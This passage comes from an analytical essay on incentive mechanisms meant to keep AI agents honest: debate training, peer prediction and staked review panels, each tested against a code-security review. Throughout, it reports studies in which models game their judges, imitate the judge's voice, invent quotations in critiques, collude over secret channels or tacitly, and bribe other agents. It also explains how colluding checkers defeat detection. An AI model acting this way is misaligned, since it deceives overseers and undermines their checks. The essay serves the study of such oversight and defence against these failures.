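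Guan and Hou write in their summary that the agents settled on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey nothing. Their measurements support a simpler explanation, at least for the smallest model. Its prover hardly changed, so it cannot have learned to exploit the estimator. The experiment shows that the agents failed to learn the game, but not that skilled players would settle on dishonesty, which would be a much bigger problem for the theory.

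They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. This fits poorly with the limits they list, which include small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct feedback on how well the prover split its claims. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days. They also left out arguments with hidden flaws, which are the reason for having an estimator. Their proposed next steps, such as training the estimator on fixed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, imply that better training might overcome the obstacles.

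The experiment still matters for anyone who relies on the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists, but in Guan and Hou's experiment, a plausible training procedure did not find one.

### Training against a critic

The most encouraging training result comes from a simpler game with much stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model decides the reward. Here the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

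The same model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a short critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob gets the rest. The experimenters kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy improved at first and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. One of her tricks was to add comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, which she was doing about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

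With Bob as the critic, Alice did not develop the same tricks, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic, and then stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. The comparison is based on four training runs with a critic and three without. The two-point gain may be less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because they were calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent.

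The study measures whether Alice's answers are right, not whether she states what she believes. In a further test that comes closer to measuring honesty, the experimenters instructed her to give wrong answers. At first she did, once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training led her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This also happened without Bob, so the change was mainly due to a judge that usually rewarded right answers.

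Bob became less honest during training. Early on he often conceded that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct work. This happened because he can expect no reward for confirming a correct answer, but gets 0.125 if a quibble about the problem's wording sways one vote in eight. With a weakened judge that could not reason at length, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. A rebuttal from Alice partly undid the harm, although she also began using capital letters and accusations.

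The experimenters also had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect a trained critic to exploit the judge by default unless the rules prevent it. In the security review, a 150-word limit might leave a rival too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

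Results from other training studies are also mixed. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-30B model in a similar game and found that solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The same model was already close to the top score on their problems, which may have left it little to learn except persuasion. An earlier study, *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), used QuALITY and assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time.

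Kenton and colleagues also tested whether their game had stabilised by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side was consistently improving, and they saw no clear sign of the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues feared. This is consistent with being near an equilibrium, but the test is weak because neighbouring versions play alike and it would miss a better strategy that neither side had tried. If this was an equilibrium, it was one in which Alice mostly solved the problems and Bob attacked her correct answers because the judge sometimes believed him.

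## Scoring agents against one another's reports

Peer prediction scores each report only by how well it helps to predict other agents' reports on the same task. It therefore requires neither a judge, as cross-examination does, nor a verdict that a report is false, as slashing does.

### Why paying for agreement fails

As with panels that vote, rewarding agents for agreement gives an agent that has found something unusual a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the engineer gives every codebase to two agents. Each finds a serious flaw in 20 per cent of codebases, and both do so in 8 per cent. An agent that has found a flaw thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other has too, while an agent that has found nothing puts that chance at 15 per cent. If the engineer awards 10 points for matching reports, an agent that has found a flaw expects 4 points for reporting it and 6 for hiding it.

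Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoided this problem for ratings of products and sellers. Their system converts each report into a probability that another rater will give a particular report, then scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. In the security review, "flaw" would be converted into a 40 per cent chance that the other agent reports a flaw, and "pass" into a 15 per cent chance. The table compares the two schemes when the other agent is honest, using the Brier score for the second.

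| What the agent found | What it reports | Expected payment for agreement | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | "Flaw" | 4 | 0.24 |
| A flaw | "Pass" | 6 | 0.30 |
| Nothing | "Pass" | 8.5 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | "Flaw" | 1.5 | 0.19 |

An agent that has found a flaw still expects the other to disagree, but under the second scheme it can report the flaw without predicting agreement, because a report of "flaw" implies only a 40 per cent chance of agreement. Honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium. Miller and colleagues add that the overseer can scale up the scores to make effort worthwhile, though the multiplier may have to be large. In this example, an agent that always reports "pass" without looking has an expected penalty only 0.0125 higher than an honest reviewer's, so the engineer would have to multiply the penalties by 80 to offset the effort of a review, if the agent values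 that effort at 1 point.

She must also know the figures of 40 and 15 per cent. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets such predictions from the respondents themselves. Each gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. In a large group of reviewers with the same beliefs as the two agents, one that has found a flaw expects 40 per cent of the group to report a flaw. It expects the group's average prediction to be only 25 per cent, because most reviewers will have found nothing and will predict 15 per cent. It therefore expects "flaw" to be more common than predicted, and reports it even though it expects to be in the minority.

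### A flaw that only one reviewer finds

Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which an agent reports honestly even though it is certain that its peer's report will be different. Each of two agents is type H or type L. In the security review, H could mean that an agent's review was clean and L that it found a flaw. Half of the codebases are sound, and for these both agents are type H. For the other half, exactly one agent is type L, and it is equally likely to be either one. Both agents always want the company to release the code, while the engineer wants to release it only if both reviews are clean.

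A type-H agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent is also type H. A type-L agent knows that the other agent is type H. If the engineer paid for agreement, the type-L agent would therefore hide the flaw.

The example uses a quadratic score, which is closely related to the Brier score. An agent's report implies a probability for each possible report by its peer. The agent's score is twice the probability implied for the peer's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the implied probabilities. A report of H implies probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whose squares add up to 5/9. A report of L implies 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 1.

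| Agent's report | Score if the peer reports H | Score if the peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 2 × 2/3 − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2 × 1/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 |
| L | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the peer is honest, a type-H agent expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 from reporting H, and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 from reporting L. A type-L agent is sure that the peer will report H, so it gets 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types therefore expect 2/9 more from reporting honestly.

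The score alone would not stop an agent from lying to get the code released. The reward therefore also subtracts whatever the agent gains from a release, and imposes an unlimited penalty on any action other than the one the engineer prescribes. The agent's report then affects its reward only through the score.

### What the general result requires

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any number of types and any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as there are at least two agents and no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about its peers. The designer multiplies the score by a number Λ large enough to outweigh anything an agent could gain by claiming another type's preferences. Any Λ of at least M/δ is enough, where M is the largest such gain and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs.

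In the two-type example, δ is 2/9, so Λ would have to be 45 if a lie could gain an agent 10 points. If the two types instead put the chance of a clean report from their peer at 50 and 51 per cent, δ is only 0.0002 and Λ rises to 50,000. The proof therefore relies on rewards that cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit. Training rewards come close to this, although a multiplier of 50,000 would also magnify every chance mismatch between honest reports. A deposit that an agent has to fund is far too small.

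No multiplier helps if two types hold the same beliefs about the other agents. Suppose one agent has a private list of vulnerabilities, and what it finds there doesn't help predict what the other agents will find. Its beliefs about their findings are the same whether or not it finds a flaw, so the score gives it no reason to report one.

The designer must also know which beliefs each type holds and which preferences the reward has to cancel. An engineer who knew all this about her coding agents would already have solved much of her problem. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and say they would prefer mechanisms that depend less on the fine details of agents' beliefs.

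### Making each agent's reward depend on the other's answer

Another example uses the gap between two agents' answers to correct biases of unknown size. Suppose two agents know that a repair will take 100 hours. One prefers to report 110 and the other 90, and each loses the square of the distance between its report and its preferred figure. The engineer knows only that the agents' biases are equal and opposite.

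In this special case, the coupled reward penalizes disagreement. If the penalty is 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two reports, the agents report 101 and 99. A larger penalty brings both closer to 100. This equilibrium is unique because each agent's own preference gives it a reason not to settle on an arbitrary number.

The general version allows unequal biases, as long as they point in opposite directions and the engineer knows the formula linking one to the other. If she has the formula wrong, the agents' reports still move closer together, but towards the wrong figure. With preferred figures of 110 and 94, the same penalty produces reports of about 103 and 101. If both agents prefer 110, both report 110, so there is no disagreement to penalise. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to design the rewards when the biases can vary independently.

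### A language model as the expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, avoid having to specify the agents' beliefs by asking another language model to make the predictions. Several participants answer the same question, and the method scores them as follows:

1. It picks one participant as the source, whose answer it will score, and another as the target.
2. The expert, a separate and possibly much weaker model, reads the question and some of the target's answers to earlier questions. The method records the probability the expert gives to the target's exact answer.
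3. The expert does this again after reading the source's answer as well.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The method repeats this for every pairing and every expert, and adds up each source's gains.

Suppose the expert estimates a 2 per cent chance that the second coding agent will report that the login page accepts expired sessions. After reading the first agent's report of the same flaw, the expert raises its estimate to 20 per cent. The first agent scores log(0.20) − log(0.02), or about 2.3. A vague report that the code looks fine would not change the estimate and would score zero.

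In the paper's example, three participants answer a question about when a rule of evidence does not apply. Eve's answer lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so she loses 16.4 points. The final scores are 34.9 for Ruth, 33.8 for Grace and −16.7 for Eve. Ruth picked one of the listed exceptions and Grace picked "all of the above", so the scores do not necessarily favour the most complete answer. Each score also includes how well the answer helps to predict itself, which accounts for 24.3 of Grace's points. The proofs leave this term out, and a later version of the algorithm drops it.

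The method assumes that someone who knows more can often predict the answers of those who know less. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, though three is tempting. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, but someone who thinks the answer is three has no reason to predict that others will say four.

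The method scores agents only on their answers and leaves prediction to the expert, because rewarding agents for predicting their peers while remaining unpredictable themselves would not work. An agent could predict honestly and answer the actual question at random. The expert can earn a reward for accurate probabilities, though the experiments did not train experts on this reward.

### The two theorems

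The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start with the same prior beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers from participants and honest probabilities from experts then form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no agent expects to gain by changing its strategy, given what it knows. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about another. At the honest equilibrium, a participant's average score is the mutual information between its answer and those of its peers. A participant cannot increase this quantity by disguising its answer, because nothing it derives from its honest answer can reveal more about its peers' answers than the honest answer does.

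Models trained on different data are unlikely to share a prior. The second theorem allows participants and experts to start with different beliefs, as long as those beliefs are drawn independently from the same population and the disagreements are limited. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then very likely to be close to an equilibrium, meaning that an agent can gain little by deviating. The group must be larger if the beliefs differ more or if the permitted gain from deviating is smaller. Adding copies of one model would add participants but not the independent beliefs that the theorem needs.

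A flaw that only one agent knows about remains a problem. According to the slides, Alice gains nothing by reporting information unrelated to anything Bob or the expert knows. The slides suggest using a large and diverse group, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. The type-L agent in the earlier example avoided the problem only because it could infer from its own finding exactly what its peer had found.

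### What happened with real models

Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then tried to undo that training. Participants answered questions from a pool of about 37,000, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored their answers. For each question, the researchers paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trained the deceptive model to prefer the first. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

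| Deceptive training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | – | – |
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper says this recovered most of the drop, but "half or a little more" would be closer. Still, peer prediction with the tiny expert worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter AI judge.

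The experiment shows that the scores can pick out better answers from a pool that contains some. It is weaker evidence about equilibrium, because the researchers fixed the training pairs in advance. The model therefore could not be rewarded for discovering a new way to raise its score, the way Alice was when she learned to imitate her judge's voice. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of honesty, although a reasonable one for a model that had just learned to give false answers.

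A second set of tests compared how well the two methods distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. The participants in each test were copies of one model, some instructed to give false but convincing answers. The AI judges did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally did better as the size gap grew.

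Qiu and colleagues explain this using the example of a juror who must predict what a defendant will say. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out the answer with little help from an informant. A much weaker juror depends on the informant, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more harm, which widens the gap between the two informants' scores. They found similar results with participants from different model families and with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading.

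The appendices contain less favourable results. One test measured the correlation between the scores and whether each answer was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
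| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. The researchers point out that even a good continuous score will have a low correlation with a right-or-wrong result. This explains the small correlations but not the negative ones. The largest judge produced the best result in the table, so an overseer with a capable judge may not want to use peer prediction at all.

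Another test counted how often an honest participant outscored a deceptive copy of itself. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, this happened on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, and the share did not rise or fall steadily with the difference in size between the two. The correlation between average score and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

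Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but it means the method still needs some known answers. The engineer would have to collect reviews of code whose flaws she already knew, and hope that the expert she chose using those cases also worked on the others.

### Equilibria in which nobody looks

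Like payment for matching reports, peer prediction can have equilibria in which agents ignore what they found. In the example of the two reviewers with the Brier penalty, if one always reports "pass", the other does best to report "pass" too. Each then has a penalty of 0.0225, compared with an average of 0.15 when both are honest, and neither has to do any work.

The two-type example also has such equilibria. If one agent always reports L, the other does best to always report H, and if one always reports H, the other does best to always report L. When the agents report this way, the engineer never releases any code. In another equilibrium, both agents ignore their reviews and report H with probability 5/6. Each earns 2/3 on average, the same as if both were honest, so if reviewing took even slight effort, guessing would be more attractive. Bergemann and colleagues say they leave ruling out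 unwanted equilibria to future work.

The logarithmic score of Qiu and colleagues does better on this point. If every agent always gives the same answer, their reports convey no information and they all earn zero. With the reviewers' probabilities, honest reporting earns each agent about 0.028 per review. The difference is small, but the engineer can scale it up. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, because an agent whose peers always say "pass" cannot earn anything by being honest.

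Other schemes reward information without requiring the engineer to know the agents' beliefs. One puts two agents' reports on many codebases into a two-by-two table and bases the reward on its determinant. With two honest reviewers, both report a flaw in 8 per cent of cases, neither does in 68 per cent, and each alone reports one in 12 per cent. The determinant is 0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04. If one agent hides half the flaws it finds, the determinant drops to 0.02. If either agent always reports "pass", it is zero.

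The engineer can base both agents' payments on the square of the determinant. If the codebases are similar and each agent treats them all alike, an agent cannot raise its expected payment by distorting its reports, whatever the other agent does. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that no payment of this general kind works with three or fewer shared tasks. With four or five tasks and two possible reports, the determinant payment is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. If the number of tasks is random, another scheme needs fewer than three tasks on average.

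An agent that swapped every "pass" and "flaw" would only change the sign of the determinant, so it would earn as much as an honest one. Swapped reports would also earn as much as honest ones under the mutual-information score if all the agents swapped and the expert learned to expect it. The engineer would need a few codebases with known flaws to work out which word means what.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which several models built on different base models evaluate another model's output and are rewarded for their evaluations with a determinant-based score. The paper proves that a truthful equilibrium exists and that the evaluators' behaviour converges to one under a particular learning rule. The rule does not retrain the models, so the proof does not cover models trained on the score in the usual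 way.

### Errors that predict one another

Even at the honest equilibrium, a high score is not evidence that the code is safe. If two reviewers share a mistaken belief about a software library, both will honestly pass code that relies on it, and both can score highly because each report helps predict the other.

Such overlaps are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although no public information links the two. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so better agents may make the problem worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent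 of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, while at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. Six of the questions stumped all four models, and when models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. There were too few shared errors to rule out that the overlap was due to chance.

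An agent that spots a flaw most of its peers miss can lose points for being right. In theory, its report should help an expert predict the peers' reports, if the expert recognises that the agent knows more than its peers and that they will probably miss the flaw. But an expert that expects the next report to resemble the last one would lower its estimate for "pass", and the agent would lose points when its peers reported "pass".

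An experiment in the appendix to Qiu and colleagues' paper suggests that this can happen. Four copies of the same model answered questions, and the researchers told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, honesty generally remained the better choice for each copy even when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive copies could not coordinate, but sharing a model and an instruction was apparently enough to make their false answers useful for predicting one another.

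Agents may also find something easier to agree on than the truth. Suppose half of the codebases have tidy comments, and two reviewers always agree on which ones. If both report "pass" for tidy code and "flaw" for the rest, each earns about 0.69 per review under the logarithmic score, roughly 25 times what honest reports about security would earn. The first theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that each participant has a single private answer and covers only ways of disguising it, whereas a coding agent can also choose what to look at. Copies of one model could learn during training to report on the same superficial feature, without any agreement to do so.

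## Collusion: when agents do not act separately

Agents collude when they coordinate their reports and defeat a mechanism that assumes they act separately. Copies of one model that all report on how tidy the comments are instead of on security are colluding in this sense, even if none of them proposed it. Other agents collude by agreement, for example when a reviewer promises to overlook a flaw in return for a share of the gain.

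### What each mechanism takes for granted

A bonded challenge works only if the challenger wants to win. A challenger colluding with the coding agent can stay silent, or file a weak objection that fails and makes the report look as if it survived a real test. Debate has the same weakness, because the judge hears only the flaws the rival chooses to raise.

In cross-examination, the copies of an agent must not be able to compare answers. Agreeing beforehand does less damage, because it commits all the copies to one account, which a rival can then attack.

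A staked panel works only if most of its members are honest, and peer prediction works only if the agents don't settle on a shared answer unrelated to the code. The engineer's random audits depend least on such assumptions because no other agent's vote affects the result, but a colluding agent could still help the coding agent hide evidence from her.

### Agreed and tacit collusion

Some language models make explicit pacts when they can communicate secretly. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), models played a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, and some of them could use a secret channel. Over 31 games they sent 1,869 messages through it. They used about 12 per cent of the messages to coordinate bluffs, and others to choose an opponent to eliminate together or to assure each other of their loyalty.

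When agents agree to collude, they leave messages that an overseer might find. She can try to prevent such agreements by cutting the channel the agents use, but they may find another.

Agents can collude tacitly, without communicating. Suppose two agents must each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices match 1 per cent of the time, but people do much better because many of them pick 1, 50 or 100. Game theorists call such obvious choices focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 models for focal points, using 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

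In the main comparison, seven open models matched one another more often than people did when asked simply to pick an answer. The models' advantage shrank when both were asked to coordinate, and people then did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched more often than a mixed group.

More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. One of them often deliberated at length and then chose the first option on a shuffled list. The engineer could therefore disrupt some tacit coordination by giving each reviewer the files in a different order, though this would not remove habits the reviewers share from training. The experiment shows how easily models converge, but it does not show how willing they are to deceive, because the questions were harmless and no model gained by lying.

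### Why rivals may go easy on each other

Debate is zero-sum, which discourages collusion within a single game. If the winner takes 10 points from the loser, the two agents' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do, so no agreement can leave both better off.

The argument fails if the agents also care about something outside the game. Suppose that releasing the code is worth 4 points to each of them, and the rival has found a real flaw. If it attacks, it wins 10 points. If it keeps quiet, it loses 10 points in the debate but gains 4 when the company releases the code, so it ends up with −6. Keeping quiet leaves it 16 points worse off than attacking, so in a single game it would attack.

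Now suppose the two agents swap roles in the next debate, and the code is flawed again. If the other agent keeps quiet too, the first rival gets 14 points instead of −10, a gain of 24. Over the two debates, each agent is 8 points better off than if both had attacked. An agent that knew they would never meet again would have no reason to keep quiet in return, but agents that expect many more debates may find the pact worth keeping.

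Agents that share a goal can collude without exchanging favours. If two copies of a model both want the code released and care little about points, the rival loses on purpose. Deposits don't prevent this if one company owns both agents, because the company loses no money when one agent's deposit goes to the other. An engineer who wants the agents to oppose each other therefore has to look at who owns them and what else they stand to gain, as well as at the rules of the game.

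Training on the judge's verdicts may counteract collusion. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to attack even correct answers, which is the opposite of colluding. But the critic was rewarded only for winning, and the two sides had nothing to gain by cooperating.

Repetition also raises the deposit needed for deterrence. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) models coalitions whose members leak information to one another. In a single round, deterrence works if the coalition stands to lose at least as much as it can gain in that round. If one leak can keep producing gains in later rounds, no fixed deposit is guaranteed to be enough unless there is a limit on how many rounds the leak affects. For example, a leak worth 10 points in each of the next 30 reviews would be worth 300 points in all. If the designer can isolate each round from the others, the deposit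 only has to cover the largest possible gain from a single round.

### What a coalition does to deterrence

Under the deterrence condition for slashing, a liar that keeps its gain of 10 points and faces a detection rate of 0.2 must have more than 50 points at stake to be deterred. Suppose the coding agent shares the gain equally with a reviewer, and both have deposits. Each gains 5 points, so a stake of just over 25 points each would deter them. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a scheme for supply chains, includes this calculation and a warning that partners may lower the detection rate by covering for each other. If the reviewer's help cut that rate from 0.2 to 0.05, deterring them would take a stake of more than 100 points each.

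A larger coalition can also be easier to detect, because any member might reveal it. *TEE-BFT* (2025) assumes this of companies that run data centres. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 19 per cent for two members and 41 per cent for five. This would not apply to copies of a model that collude tacitly, since they have no plan to reveal.

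The danger is greatest when the colluders are the checkers themselves. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy of AI agents in which several agents check each important piece of work and vote on it. Their model has k checkers, of whom c collude and always vote to approve. Each honest checker has a probability p of spotting a subtle fault. If the honest checkers hold a majority, Ruan and Zhang put the detection rate at:

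1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶜ

This is the probability that at least one honest checker spots the fault. If the colluders are the majority, detection falls to zero, because they can approve the work regardless of what the others find.

Suppose three checkers vote on the payment service, p is 0.5, the liar gains 10 points and keeps them, and there is no false slashing. The formula then gives the figures in the second and third columns below.

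| Colluding checkers | Detection rate in the formula | Stake must exceed | Detection rate if two must object | Stake must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 11.4 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 | 75% | 13.3 | 25% | 40 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | No stake is enough | 0 | No stake is enough |

Under the voting rule that Ruan and Zhang describe, two votes out of three decide the outcome, so the formula does not fit. If only one honest checker spots the flaw, the other two vote to approve and outvote it. Detection therefore requires two checkers to object, and the last two columns are calculated on that basis. One colluder then halves the detection rate and doubles the stake, so a coalition does serious damage well before it has a majority.

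The engineer could instead let a single objection send the code to her for review. With two colluders, the remaining honest checker would still catch the flaw half the time. But one mistaken checker could also hold up sound code, so she would have more false alarms to deal with.

Ruan and Zhang then average over coalitions of different sizes. They assume that each checker has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others, which gives an average detection rate of 80.5 per cent. AgentCity takes only a third of the stake when it catches an offence, so deterring the theft of a $100,000 task requires a stake of about $376,000. If two checkers have to object, the average detection rate falls to about 41 per cent and the required stake rises to about $738,000. An honest agent gets its stake back, but Ruan and Zhang note that tying up such sums could leave the work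 to well-funded operators. They assumed these probabilities and have yet to measure them.

The average detection rate is the right figure for an agent that does not know who is on the panel. A coalition that has secured two of the three votes knows it will not be detected, so no deposit deters it. If each checker has a 12 per cent chance of colluding, colluders would hold a majority on about 4 per cent of panels of three, 1.4 per cent of panels of five and 0.5 per cent of panels of seven. Choosing the panel at random after the coding agent has submitted its report would make it harder to arrange votes in advance.

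Larger panels help much less if the checkers are copies of one model. When one copy is willing to collude, the others probably are too, so the share of corrupt panels could stay near 12 per cent however many copies the engineer adds. Honest copies also tend to miss the same flaws. Ruan and Zhang calculate that if honest checkers always succeed or fail together, three detect no more than one, and the deposit in their example rises by 68 per cent. They recommend using models from several providers.

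The engineer's own audits keep the detection rate at 0.2 or above even when every checker is corrupt, so a stake of just over 50 is still enough, provided that the coding agent's partners cannot also hide the flaw from her.

### Paying a member to inform

An overseer can also try to break up a coalition from within. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) design a reward for informers in teams of robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that knows of a planned collusion can report it anonymously, posting a second deposit of the same size. The system manager then watches whether the accused agents do what the informer predicted. If they do, the informer receives their deposits. If they don't, the informer loses its second deposit.

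Suppose the coding agent and a reviewer agree to pass flawed code. Each has a deposit of 60 points and would gain 10 from the plan. The manager pays only for the first valid report, and if both inform, each is equally likely to be first. The payoffs for either agent are:

| | Partner stays silent | Partner informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent** | +10 | −60 |
| **Informs** | +60 | 0 on average |

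Each agent does better by informing, whatever its partner does. Both can work this out beforehand, so neither has much reason to trust the other with the plan. In larger coalitions, the informer collects more deposits, which makes betrayal even more tempting.

Liu and colleagues set the deposit by comparing the informer's reward with the most that collusion could bring. In the worst case, two agents take all the work and split the profit, so the deposit must be at least half the profit on all the tasks. This bound leaves out what colluders save by not doing tasks they are paid for, although an earlier formula in the paper includes it.

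The manager gives no reward once the collusion has begun to do harm, so the informer gains nothing by waiting. An agent that joins in and reports afterwards keeps its 10 points but loses the 60-point reward. However, this rule also removes the incentive to report harm already under way, which the engineer would still want to know about.

#### False accusations

Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes false accusations unprofitable, but this does not follow from their own formula. Suppose an agent invents a coalition of n members, including itself, and the manager believes it with probability p. With deposits of D, it expects to gain p(n − 1)D and to lose (1 − p)D. The total is:

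(pn − 1)D

A false accuser expects to lose points only if p, the probability that the manager believes the accusation, is less than 1/n, where n is the number of agents in the invented coalition. For a coalition of five, the manager must believe fewer than one false accusation in five. Raising the deposit does not change this threshold, because the reward grows in proportion. If the manager believes one false accusation in four, the accuser expects to gain 15 points with deposits of 60 and 30 points with deposits of 120. Requiring a separate deposit for each accused agent would help, since lying would then be unprofitable whenever the manager believes fewer than half of false accusations. It would also make honest informing harder for an agent with little money.

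Liu and colleagues rely on the manager's observations to keep p low. This may work for a robot accused of planning to block a doorway, but it works badly in the security review. There, an agent could accuse an honest reviewer of planning to pass the code. If the reviewer found nothing, it would pass the code anyway and appear to confirm the accusation.

A true accusation can fail too, if the colluders learn of it and abandon the plan. Liu and colleagues expect colluders to have made deposits with one another, which would compensate the informer in that case. Such deposits can also deter informing, because a coalition can take them from any member that betrays it. To prevent this, the design hides the informer's identity, and an outsider facing ten agents has only a one in ten chance of guessing it, but in a coalition of two, the other member knows who informed.

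#### What the experiments found

In the main simulation, ten agents shared 1,000 tasks worth 100 points each. Without collusion, they completed 70.5 per cent of the tasks. When two agents colluded to block the others, they completed 62.3 per cent, and adding an informer brought this back to 70.5 per cent. The experimenters had built the informer into the test, so this result shows what happens after a report but not whether an agent would make one. Every false accusation failed. False accusers earned about 6,000 points, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, a difference equal to the deposit they lost.

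Other tests let language models choose whether to collude. With no deposit, all three models always did. At the least random setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding entirely at a deposit of 1,000 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000. At the most random setting, it took 3,000 to 4,000 points to bring all the models close to zero. Both the reward and the anonymity mattered:

| Model and deposit | Full design | Part removed | Collusion without it |
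|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1,000 points | 63% | Anonymity | 85% |
| GPT-5.4, 500 points | 53% | Reward for informing | 67% |

Collusion fell as the deposit rose instead of disappearing at the first mention of a penalty. This is some of the more direct evidence that language models respond to the size of a stake, although the stakes were points that existed only in the simulation. But the models did not follow the theory closely. If the tasks cost nothing to perform, the worst-case formula would call for a deposit of 50,000 points, and far smaller ones were enough. Without the reward for informing, DeepSeek's collusion rate also rose again at high deposits, to 53 per cent at 4,000 points, which simple deterrence would not predict.

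Liu and colleagues also tried the design on two robot arms and a small robot car. Without it, one arm offered the car a share of its earnings to block the other arm, and the car invited both arms to bid for its help. When the design was in place, the models declared that they would not collude, and several offered to report others. In a separate comparison, agents under the design reportedly lost no accuracy on eight question sets relative to agents that had not been attacked. This result adds little, because the comparison treats the attacks as prevented from the start, while two other defences had to recover from attacks already under way.

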